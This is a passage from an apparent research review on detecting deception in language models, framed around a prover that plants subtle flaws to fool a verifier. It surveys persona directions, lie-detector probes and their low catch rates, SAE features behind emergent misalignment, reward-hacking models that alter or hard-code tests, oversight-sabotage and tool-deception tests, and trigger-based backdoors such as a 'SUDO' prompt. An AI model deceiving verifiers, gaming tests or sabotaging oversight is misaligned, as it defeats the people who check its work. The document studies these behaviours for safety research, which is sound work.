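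Persona directions did better on tests other than false denials. On Llama, the extended contrast scored 0.916, compared with an average of 0.732 for a probe trained on one of the benchmark's datasets and tested on the others. The extended contrast also beat contrasts between randomly chosen roles, 97.5% of which scored below 0.828, so the choice of roles matters. It beat the single-dataset probes on Mistral and Gemma too, but did worse on Qwen. Qwen had often failed to play its roles, so the researchers rewrote the prompts. This raised the share of answers that were fully in character from 28% to 69%, but the contrast still failed.

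One comparison makes it unclear what the good scores measure. With the false denials left out, the contrast between sycophantic and blunt personas transferred best on Llama, scoring 0.936 against 0.917 for the extended contrast, even though none of the sycophantic or blunt roles was designed to be deceptive. Sycophancy and deception may share a representation, which would fit the shared-representation hypothesis, but both contrasts could also be responding to a smooth, evasive manner common to many of the benchmark's lies.

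The steering results fit the second reading slightly better. Al Zami and colleagues tested Llama on 27 scenarios, each with an embarrassing fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the extended contrast to the activations lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random directions had no clear effect. The steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive personas, so the contrast may reduce disclosure by changing how the model speaks. A single AI reader labeled the answers without knowing which were steered.

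A detector with a good AUROC can still miss most lies when its false alarm rate is kept low. Al Zami and colleagues set the cutoffs for six detectors so that each flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. The highest share of lies that any detector caught was 47% on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 23% on Mistral and 3% on Qwen. If a prover wrote 1,000 solutions and 100 of them were lies, an overseer would catch 47 lies at the Llama rate or three at the Qwen rate, and would wrongly flag nine honest solutions in either case.

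### A helpful-minus-sneaky direction for a prover

Nobody appears to have built a persona direction for a prover, but the method is easy to adapt. The experimenter writes several versions of the helpful and sneaky prompts, matched in length, and samples solutions to the same problems under all of them. Checking the final answer replaces the judge's trait score, and the verifier's score can serve as the coherence test. The direction is the average activation over helpful solutions minus the average over sneaky ones. A higher projection onto this direction means the prover's activations are more like those in its helpful role.

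Such a direction would mostly measure the role. In the toy model used earlier, the sneaky prompt shifts the activations by $3r$ and a false solution shifts them by $f$. Let $e_h$ and $e_s$ be the shares of wrong solutions in the helpful and sneaky roles. If the experimenter keeps every solution, the direction is

$$\bar h_{\text{helpful}}-\bar h_{\text{sneaky}}=-\big[3r+(e_s-e_h)f\big]$$

With $e_h=0.4$ and $e_s=0.9$, roughly the rates in Kirchner and colleagues' game, the falsehood term shrinks to $0.5f$. The direction's cosine then has a magnitude of 0.99 with the role and only 0.16 with falsehood, and the direction would detect wrong solutions within the helpful role with an AUROC of about 0.55. Filtering the solutions by their answers restores the full $f$ but raises the AUROC only to 0.59, as calculated earlier.

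Averaging over tokens makes this problem worse because it dilutes a local flaw but not the role. Suppose a solution has 150 tokens, the role shifts each of them by one unit along $r$, and the false step shifts 15 of them by one unit along $f$. The average shift is then $r+0.1f$, so the role's contribution is ten times as large as the false step's, even though the two are equal at the flawed tokens.

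Wording would add to the problem early in training, before the obvious differences in style between the roles disappear. A direction built in the last round would capture less surface style, but the roles' prompts would still differ and affect the activations.

An experimenter who wants to measure the role should therefore do so on purpose, using only right solutions from both roles. Let $\hat r$ be the unit vector that points from the helpful role's average to the sneaky role's. If a helpful prover knowingly misleads, for instance because it believes the verifier has a faulty answer key, the experimenter can calculate how far it has moved towards the sneaky role:

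$$\phi=\frac{(\bar h_{\text{helpful lie}}-\bar h_{\text{helpful right}})\cdot\hat r}{(\bar h_{\text{sneaky right}}-\bar h_{\text{helpful right}})\cdot\hat r}$$

All of the averages should come from problems that were not used to find $\hat r$. A value near 1 would suggest that the helpful prover lies by shifting into the sneaky role. A value near 0 would mean that it misleads without shifting toward that role. The same calculation is needed for the helpful prover's honest mistakes. If they also gave a value near 1, $\hat r$ would be measuring something about wrong answers.

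A value near 0 does not rule out that the model has switched to an ignorant character. To test for this, the experimenter could build a second direction from a prompt that asks for a sincere pupil who often makes arithmetic mistakes, then check whether knowingly wrong solutions move along it. Like the first direction, this one could mix the character with its errors, so the experimenter would also need correct solutions from the pupil to separate the two.

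The position of the flaw offers a way to cancel the role without needing right solutions from the sneaky prover, which are scarce. The experimenter splits each sneaky solution at the first false step, splits a right solution from the helpful role at the matching step, and takes a difference of differences:

$$d=(\bar h_{\text{after}}-\bar h_{\text{before}})_{\text{sneaky}}-(\bar h_{\text{after}}-\bar h_{\text{before}})_{\text{helpful}}$$

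A role shift that stays constant through the solution cancels out, as do ordinary changes between the start and end of a calculation. The cancellation would fail if the prompt's influence fades as the solution gets longer, and it would remove part of the signal if the prover represents its planned flaw from the start.

Al Zami and colleagues' knowledge direction also suggests a way to separate lies from mistakes. The experimenter could take the paint problem, which the prover can solve, and a copy that leaves out the price of a gallon, which nobody can solve. Both would be followed by the same sentence, "Each flatmate owes $100". The prover can work out that the sentence is wrong in the first case but not in the second. The two problems are otherwise almost identical, so topic and wording could explain much less of the difference than in the original study. The resulting direction might still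 detect only that a number is missing, so the experimenter should also check that it gives higher scores to wrong answers on problems the prover can solve than on complete problems it can't.

Al Zami and colleagues also recommend having the original model read a fine-tuned model's transcripts. Kim and Lee's translators start from Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model, so an experimenter could give the original model a trained translator's solutions with their prompts. If the original model's activations separated the two roles' solutions as well as the trained translator's did, the text and prompts would explain the separation, and there would be no reason to attribute it to training against the verifier.

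## Misaligned-persona features found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A persona direction built from prompts can only measure characters that the experimenter thought to describe. Another approach is to fine-tune the model and then search its activations for whatever changed. Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training models to write code with security holes. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic answers to general questions, and the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not cause the effect.

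That last control matters for a prover. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prompt presents the flaw as a study aid, so training on it might not change the model's general character. Kim and Lee's prompt is openly deceptive and gives no harmless reason for the flaw.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) widened the range of bad training data. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and they generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. One subtly wrong mathematics answer explains how to maximise a function under a constraint but includes the false claim that the method always finds the global optimum. It is much like a late-round sneaky solution, mostly sound with an error in one place.

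The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 open-ended questions. A grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Every set of wrong answers caused some misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. False answers without malice don't count, so a model could constantly mislead its users and still score 0% for misalignment.

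To find out what had changed inside, Wang and colleagues compared SAE latents before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. Their sparse autoencoder had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active at any token. They trained it on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o and kept it fixed. For each latent $i$, they calculated

$$\Delta_i=\bar z_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar z_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

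where $\bar z_i$ is the latent's average activation on the evaluation questions. They averaged $\Delta_i$ over nine misaligned models and numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

A large increase doesn't show that a latent causes misalignment, so the researchers tested this by steering. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and added each one's direction to the original GPT-4o at the same strength. They kept the 40 that most strongly caused misalignment and, for each, tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The final set was the ten latents that caused the most misalignment under this limit.

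Latent #10, the strongest, is most active on web text that quotes morally questionable people, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others concern sarcasm, and some concern fiction. None of the ten labels relates to lying, but the grader checked for malice, so the search would probably have discarded a latent that only made the model lie without malice.

Steering the original model toward latent #10 made it misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The change in the latent's activation also perfectly separated the aligned models in the study from the misaligned ones. This wasn't a fully independent test, because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents.

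### Why wrong answers might change a character

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones likely to give it. Those characters also do other bad things, which would explain why the bad behavior spreads beyond giving bad advice. As evidence, they steered the original model with latent #10 and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every bad-advice set and got worse on almost every good-advice set, so activating this latent alone achieves part of what fine-tuning on bad advice optimizes for.

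A toy calculation shows what this account implies for a prover. Suppose a model is a mixture of characters, with a share $\pi_k$ for character $k$, who writes a wrong solution with probability $p_k$. If training treats a wrong solution as evidence about who is writing, the shares become

$$\pi_k'=\frac{\pi_k\,p_k}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p_j}$$

Suppose an honest expert has a 98% share, and a liar and a sincere bungler have 1% each. The expert is wrong 1% of the time and the other two 90% of the time. After one wrong solution, the shares are about 35%, 32% and 32%. The liar and the bungler gain equally because wrong answers alone don't distinguish them. Gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the same problem arises. A prover's verifier might favour the liar if a liar's mistakes are more persuasive than a bungler's.

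In training sets of 6,000 examples, the toxic persona latent (#10) was already clearly more active when 5% of the data was malicious code or bad health advice, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A prover is rewarded for a wrong answer in about half of its training episodes, well above 5%, but the role prompt identifies those episodes. The next section covers whether a prompt can confine the change.

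### Illegal advice and false statements

The most relevant finding on shared deception comes from a wider test with 179 prompts, which scored several kinds of bad behaviour separately. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend breaking the law more often, but did not increase factual errors. Other latents, including #31, which the researchers label "sarcasm/satire", did increase factual errors.

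A sneaky prover's task is to state false things about sums, and the toxic persona latent doesn't cause that fault. Finding that latent active in both of a prover's roles would therefore do little to explain how either role produces a wrong solution. The sarcasm latent isn't an obvious candidate for a lie signal either. Sarcastic people say false things without expecting anyone to believe them, so sarcasm isn't lying by Ren and colleagues' definition.

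The training data also affected which latents became active. Training on obviously wrong advice mostly activated #31 and #55 ("sarcasm in fiction"), while training on subtly wrong advice activated #249, which responds to understatement. The models trained on insecure code differed most from the rest, being less likely to give wrong answers and more likely to mention a desire for control. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single latent. Wang and colleagues say they have suggestive evidence that distinct latents mediate specific behaviours, but a limited understanding of the relationship.

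These differences could mislead someone studying a prover over several rounds of training. As the sneaky solutions grow subtler, the active latents might change from ones for sarcasm to ones for understatement. The prover would then seem to have a new representation of deception, even if the signal marking the false step hadn't changed. Scoring a fixed set of solutions after every round, as suggested earlier for truth probes, would guard against this mistake.

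### Rewarding wrong answers

In fine-tuning on written answers, a model imitates examples, whereas a prover learns from a reward. Wang and colleagues used reward-based training on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Another model graded each answer, and worse answers received higher rewards. The training covered insecure code and advice on health, law and car maintenance.

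Misalignment increased during training in most cases, though the health run collapsed and never earned much reward. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini trained without safety data. Later checkpoints were often incoherent, so the researchers reported the last one from each run that stayed below a limit on incoherence. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written answers, they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

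The sneaky role's reward is similar in one respect and different in several others.

| | o3-mini experiment | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| What earns a reward | An inaccurate answer or insecure code | A wrong final answer that the verifier finds convincing |
| Who decides that it is wrong | A language model | A comparison with the known answer |
| What the prompt asks for | An ordinary request for code or advice | A subtle flaw |
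| Reward for right answers | Only in separately trained models | In the same model's helpful role |

In the o3-mini experiment, nothing in the request explains why bad answers are rewarded, and one way for the model to earn the reward is to adopt a worse character in every context. A sneaky prover's prompt does explain why, and the model is rewarded for correct solutions the rest of the time, so training puts less pressure on it to change in general.

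The verifier should also discourage an openly villainous style, since it would easily catch one. If the toxic persona latent stayed inactive in a trained prover, the prover's character could still have changed, because the training would favour deceptive characters who sound trustworthy.

The trained o3-mini models sometimes mentioned a persona in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", and did so much more often than models rewarded for correct advice. This evidence comes from the models' text, not their internal features. The sparse autoencoder was trained on GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show that rewards and written examples activated the same latents.

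### A latent for deception

Wang and colleagues' study of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, is closer to a prover's situation. Like a sneaky prover, the models they studied learned to satisfy a checker with work that didn't do the job. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheated its automatic tests, for example by altering the tests or hard-coding the expected results. They also examined an o3-mini model that had learned through rewards to cheat and did so about 80% of the time.

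Both models scored 0% on the 44-question misalignment test. The researchers then tried three other tests:

- Tool deception gives the model a question that it needs an unavailable tool to answer, and checks whether it confidently states an answer anyway.
- Oversight sabotage gives it a chance to remove safety checks while pursuing another objective.
- The last test asks about events after its training data ends, to see whether it invents facts.

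The GPT-4o model did worse than a non-cheating version on all three, and the o3-mini model did worse on the first two. In GPT-4o, latent #10 was also more active than in the non-cheating version, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models. This higher activation gave some warning of bad behaviour, though the behaviour was mainly deception and sabotage rather than open malice.

When the researchers repeated their model diffing on the cheating GPT-4o, they found a "deception" latent that is highly active on conversations where one character lies to another. Adding this latent to the original GPT-4o raised the scores on all three tests, and it was the second most effective latent for tool deception. The toxic persona latent raised the scores for sabotage and invented facts but not for tool deception, so the toxic persona and tool deception are at least partly separate in this model.

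This deception latent is the closest in the study to the signal that the shared-representation hypothesis requires. It comes from what the researchers call a preliminary study, and it is unclear what the latent represents. Its label describes stories about lying, not the model's own lies. The latent also made the model invent facts about events it couldn't know about, so it might just make the model more willing to make things up.

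Tool deception resembles the helpful role's bluffs on problems that the prover can't solve. An experimenter could measure a similar latent on these bluffs, on errors the sneaky role makes knowingly, and on honest mistakes. High activation on the bluffs and knowing errors, with low activation on honest mistakes, would be much better evidence of a shared deception signal than any result with the toxic persona latent.

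### The same search in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025) repeated some of this work outside OpenAI in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice. They found features for villains and sarcasm, and in Llama they also found one for manipulation and deception and another for scams. Removing ten selected features from each model substantially lowered misalignment but didn't eliminate it. In Llama, the selected features also rose surprisingly far after training on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. A prover study would therefore need the comparison model described earlier, which is rewarded for correct solutions in both roles.

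In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of four open models, one on harmful answers and one on good answers in medicine, law or security. They then subtracted the good copy's average latent activations from the harmful copy's. Features for jailbreak characters (personas that users invent to get around a model's rules), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active in the harmful copies, while features for refusals, safety and the assistant's identity were less active.

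Most of the 200 features with the largest increases were unrelated to alignment, so the researchers read the descriptions and picked about 30 features per model to steer. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, with at most 10% of steered answers incoherent.

| Model | Features that caused misalignment / features tried | Strongest feature | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
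|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 / 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 / 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 / 33 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 / 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

(The last column uses the results for each subject. A summary in the same paper gives lower maxima for Llama and Qwen.) In the two Gemma models, a single feature caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did. All the selected features together averaged much less, between 2% and 5% in the three smaller models, but randomly chosen features from the same top 200 averaged no more than 0.2%.

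Features about deception had mixed effects. Gemma 2 has one that Vetter and colleagues call "Deceptive Entrapment Tactics", which responds to disguises, bait and false pretences. Adding it produced misaligned answers only 7.1% of the time. Subtracting it from a Gemma model trained on harmful medical advice left the rate almost unchanged, at 28.3% compared with 27.5%. Llama's feature for gaslighting and abusive control had much larger effects. Adding it produced misaligned answers 20.8% of the time, and subtracting it from the Llama model trained on harmful medical advice lowered the rate from 22.9% to 6.7%.

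These figures measure harmful answers to questions about power, money and boredom, so they don't show how much either feature affects lying. Gemma 2's entrapment feature might have very little effect on an answer about ruling the world but a large effect on a worked solution meant to fool a verifier. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model wrote them from examples of text on which each feature was active. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that choosing features by their descriptions is subjective and could miss relevant ones. In their results, the size of a feature's increase didn't predict how well it steered the model, so someone looking only at the biggest changes could easily overlook features that steer it well.

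### What switches off

Training on bad answers strengthens some features and weakens others. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activation had fallen most in the misaligned GPT-4o models. The one that fell furthest, an "assistant persona" latent, is most active at the token marking the start of an assistant's reply. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

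Many of the latents that restored good behaviour did little harm when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. The researchers therefore distinguish features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it. Vetter and colleagues found a similar protective effect in open models. For example, adding Llama's assistant-role feature cut the misalignment rate in its medically trained version from 22.9% to 1.7%.

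A prover could have protective features too. Suppose adding a helpful-role feature stopped the sneaky role from lying, but removing it from the helpful role didn't cause lying. The ablation test alone would suggest that the feature was irrelevant. An experimenter should run both tests and also check whether adding the feature makes the prover truthful or just makes it ignore the sneaky prompt.

### Where the features come from

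Vetter and colleagues also looked for the kind of text that might have created the features. The models' own pre-training data isn't public, so they used a million web documents from an open collection. For each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by how strongly they activated the feature. The top documents included depictions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic commentary on many subjects. This correlation in substitute data doesn't prove that such documents created the features.

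The researchers then tested whether the documents could cause misalignment. They rewrote the top documents for three of the features as answers to questions, keeping the human author's content and tone. Fine-tuning on these answers raised the misalignment rate to at most 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote with the documents as inspiration produced a rate of up to 10.8%, with 5% incoherence. Generated answers inspired by random documents had a weaker effect, so both the subject matter and the machine-written form seem to contribute. Vetter and colleagues suggest that training may attach an existing character to the assistant role instead of creating a new one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also reports that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning.

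Wang and colleagues found a related result in mathematics: training GPT-4o on low-quality solutions written by people left latent #10 largely inactive, unlike training on machine-written wrong answers. The two sets differ in who wrote them, and Vetter and colleagues' experiment suggests that this matters, so the result doesn't show that the latent distinguishes honest mistakes from deliberate ones. A prover could provide a fairer comparison, because the same model writes both its honest mistakes and its sneaky errors.

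If a latent in a prover were active on sneaky solutions, an experimenter could also use the document ranking to interpret it, by checking which web pages activate it most. Pages about confidence tricks would suggest deception. Pupils' homework would suggest the ignorant character who sincerely gets sums wrong, and lists of common mistakes written for teachers would suggest that the prover is complying with a request.

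### From a shared character to a shared lie

Together, these studies give good evidence that features that represent a character can change a model's behaviour across many subjects. They don't show that the model has one representation of deception. The toxic persona latent can connect bad car advice to bank robbery without representing anything as false, and the latents that increase false statements aren't necessarily about misleading anyone.

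Two of the same researchers later found that one latent can affect different behaviours. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) examined a model with emergent misalignment and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Adding the same latent raised misalignment by 53% in the first model and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the second, more than any other latent they tested. The latent responds to outrage and political argument, and they call it "provocative". Two behaviours that seem dishonest could therefore share a cause that has little to do with dishonesty.

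Their method would suit a prover well because it needs only one model. They sample a good and a bad completion of the same prompt, then estimate how much each latent made the bad one more likely. Let $a_t$ be the activations at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ their average over many other prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. Let $g_t$ and $g'_t$ be the gradients of the model's prediction error on the bad and good completions. Because both completions follow the same prompt, the difference in attribution simplifies to

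$$-\big[(g_t-g'_t)\cdot d_i\big]\,\big[(a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big]$$

The first bracket measures whether the latent favours the bad completion over the good one, and the second measures how active it is. A latent needs both to score highly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that this score picked out more latents that could steer the behaviour than ranking by change in activation. The formula is an approximation because it assumes the gradient stays roughly constant, so they still checked the latents by steering.

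In the flatmates' paint problem, the experimenter would cut off a sneaky solution just before the false quotient and sample continuations. Some would give the correct value, 2.875, and others a wrong number. The experimenter would then give the prover a reason to lie in its helpful role, repeat the procedure on a helpful solution, and compare the highest-scoring latents in the two roles. If any latents scored highly in both, the experimenter would repeat the procedure on the helpful role's unintentional errors and discard any latents that scored highly there too. Steering with the remaining latents would show whether they affect deliberate errors in both roles.

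Wang and colleagues warn that their own search was relatively easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could spot it, and a brief, narrow fine-tuning run had changed the model conspicuously. Longer training might alter the activations so much that an autoencoder built for the original model would describe them poorly. Kirchner and colleagues restart the prover in every round, which would limit this drift, but an experimenter should still check how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the trained prover's activations in each role. If reconstruction is less accurate in the sneaky role, the two roles could appear to share fewer features than they do.

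## Whether misaligned models share one direction, and whether a prompt can confine it

If training on bad car advice and training on bad medical advice strengthen the same character, the two models should change internally in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that such models do. Later studies support this for some kinds of training data and dispute it for others. A similar question applies to a prover, which is a single model with two roles.

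### One direction across several fine-tunes

Soligo and colleagues' misalignment direction is the difference between the averages for a fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction induces misalignment, and removing it reduces misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that one model's direction could also suppress misalignment in another. The suppression is stronger evidence than the similarity, because misaligned answers may share a tone that makes the directions similar even if they don't control behaviour.

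In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf looked for the shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The method is a same-text comparison between a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and one that describes the speaker as carefully cautious. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and extreme sports, and kept the four directions in each that accounted for most of the difference. Four directions span a subspace, and the overlap between two subspaces is

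$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$$

where $k$ is 4, and the $u_i$ and $v_j$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the first and second subspace. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $4/5120$, or 0.00078, for random ones in this model. Between domains it averaged 0.513.

Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, since a formal tone is much the same in medicine and in code. High overlap alone therefore doesn't indicate a shared character. But the shared persona directions had an overlap of only 0.182 with the shared style directions, so style explains only a small part of the persona directions.

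Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. When the subspace was added to the original model, before this fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers rose with the strength of the addition, reaching 45.4%. Adding a random vector produced none. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned cut the misalignment by only 36%. The model therefore seems to need this subspace to learn the misalignment, but may express much of it without the subspace afterwards.

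These results come from one author and one model. Removing the direction during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour the model was supposed to learn, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0. Part of that drop occurred because Nadaf scored both behaviours on the same alignment scale. Even so, the experiment can't show whether the model lost only its misalignment or the ability to represent any bad character. Ablating a direction in a prover could be ambiguous in the same way. The sneaky role might become truthful because the model could no longer play a sneaky character, whether or not the direction marked lies.

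Haseeb and Tahir studied the attention heads that produce misalignment directions. They fine-tuned three copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each copy, they moved one head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far the activations at layer 23 shifted towards the copy's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. All the top-ranked heads came from the six layers just below layer 23, which have 96 heads in total. If each copy's top five were chosen at random from those 96, the expected number common to all three would be about 0.014.

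They then replaced the top five heads' outputs in each copy with the original model's. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads also had similar effects in each copy. When Haseeb and Tahir put one copy's outputs for the three heads into another, this restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred. The test used only nine prompts, and the medical copy had written all the fixed answers. The study also did not include a model trained on insecure code.

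### Where the similarity stops

That omission matters because Li and colleagues found that the directions diverge with insecure code. They repeated the extraction on two larger models with more varied training data. In some training sets, they rewrote the examples as coding tasks without changing the content, so a wrong rule about who can give blood became a function containing the same rule.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine across layers |
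|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

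Training on bad medical advice and training on a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos produced nearly the same direction, though the two have little in common except their conversational format. Changing only the format of the medical advice lowered the cosine similarity to 0.46. Some of what earlier studies identified as a common misalignment direction could therefore reflect the kind of conversation in the training data.

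Low cosines can mislead, but Li and colleagues also tested the directions by removing them. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, while removing instead the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. The comparison included no random direction, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from disturbing the model. Still, removing a direction that carries misalignment in one fine-tuned model can't be relied on to reduce misalignment in another.

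The findings disagree mainly because the researchers compared different training sets. Haseeb and Tahir used medical, financial and sports advice. Nadaf compared the internal changes in models fine-tuned separately on the same three kinds of advice and found them very similar, with a score of 0.90 against 0.11 for random changes. Li and colleagues also found high similarity within this group. The similarity does not hold when one dataset has a different format.

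Nadaf's persona subspace extended to code, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result. But Nadaf derived the subspace from descriptions of a reckless speaker, not from a model trained on insecure code. The original model may represent a reckless programmer much like a reckless doctor, while training on insecure code may also change other things. One of Nadaf's results fits this explanation. Training on financial and sports advice together made misaligned answers more likely than the two separate effects would predict, but the pairs that involved code showed no such interaction.

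Response length can also distort these comparisons. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once. They also found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of misalignment.

A prover's helpful and sneaky roles both write worked solutions to the same kinds of problem, so their outputs would not differ in format the way code differs from advice. If a direction learned from the sneaky role failed to transfer to lies told knowingly in the helpful role, format would be an unlikely explanation.

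Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They took 822 user prompts and measured how far each lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts that were farther away got less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When a system prompt told models to be evil, without fine-tuning, the average correlation was near zero, though it varied greatly from model to model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could also predict from a model's activations before fine-tuning how aligned its answers would be afterward.

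This is good evidence against a persona that takes over everywhere. But there could still be a persona that appears mainly when the prompt resembles the training data, and that kind matters most for a model with two roles.

### Misbehaviour behind a prompt

Researchers have trained several models that misbehave only in certain contexts. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography. Those 90 questions all requested a distinctive answer format. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but it took on Hitler's character and became broadly misaligned when a prompt requested that format.

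In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model that more closely resembles a prover. They fine-tuned it on 500 malicious answers and 500 good answers to the same questions, and put a short trigger, such as "SUDO", before the questions with malicious answers. After training, the malicious trait rose sharply when the trigger was present and stayed near its original level when it was absent. The same held for sycophancy and confident fabrication. Training on a balanced set of good and bad answers can therefore give one network two behaviours that stay mostly separate.

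Su and colleagues also report that triggered personas and ordinary emergent misalignment involve overlapping internal representations of character. According to Nadaf, the evidence comes from projecting activations onto persona vectors, which shows an association but not that the overlap causes the behaviour.

A sneaky prompt contains a request for the bad answer, whereas a trigger like "SUDO" gives no reason for it. Inoculation prompting is closer to the sneaky prompt in this respect, because developers add a request for the bad behaviour to every bad training example. They leave the request out when they use the model. The request is supposed to explain the behaviour, so that training doesn't change the model's general character.

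In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried to confine misalignment to a prompt by training models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well without that prompt, but the prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, and "You write secure code" did so to some extent.

Dubiński and colleagues found many more such cases. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler character with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and that prompt later produced the character almost every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced it at a substantial rate, though the results varied widely between training runs. If a prover behaved this way, telling it never to insert a subtle flaw could move it towards the sneaky role.

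They also re-examined the models trained on insecure code meant for teaching, a control that had seemed harmless in earlier work. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a note with the question said the user was preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, even though the note also said the answer would contain no intentional errors. In GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. Presenting a flaw as a study aid, as Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prompt does, may therefore hide a change in character instead of preventing it.

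In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 confident wrong answers to trivia questions. The answers were written under a prompt to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully, and the same prompt was used in fine-tuning. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to trivia. Under the training prompt, 21.6% of its responses were misaligned when another model had written the training data, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written it. In the second case, the misalignment disappeared under similar prompts and under prompts with the opposite meaning.

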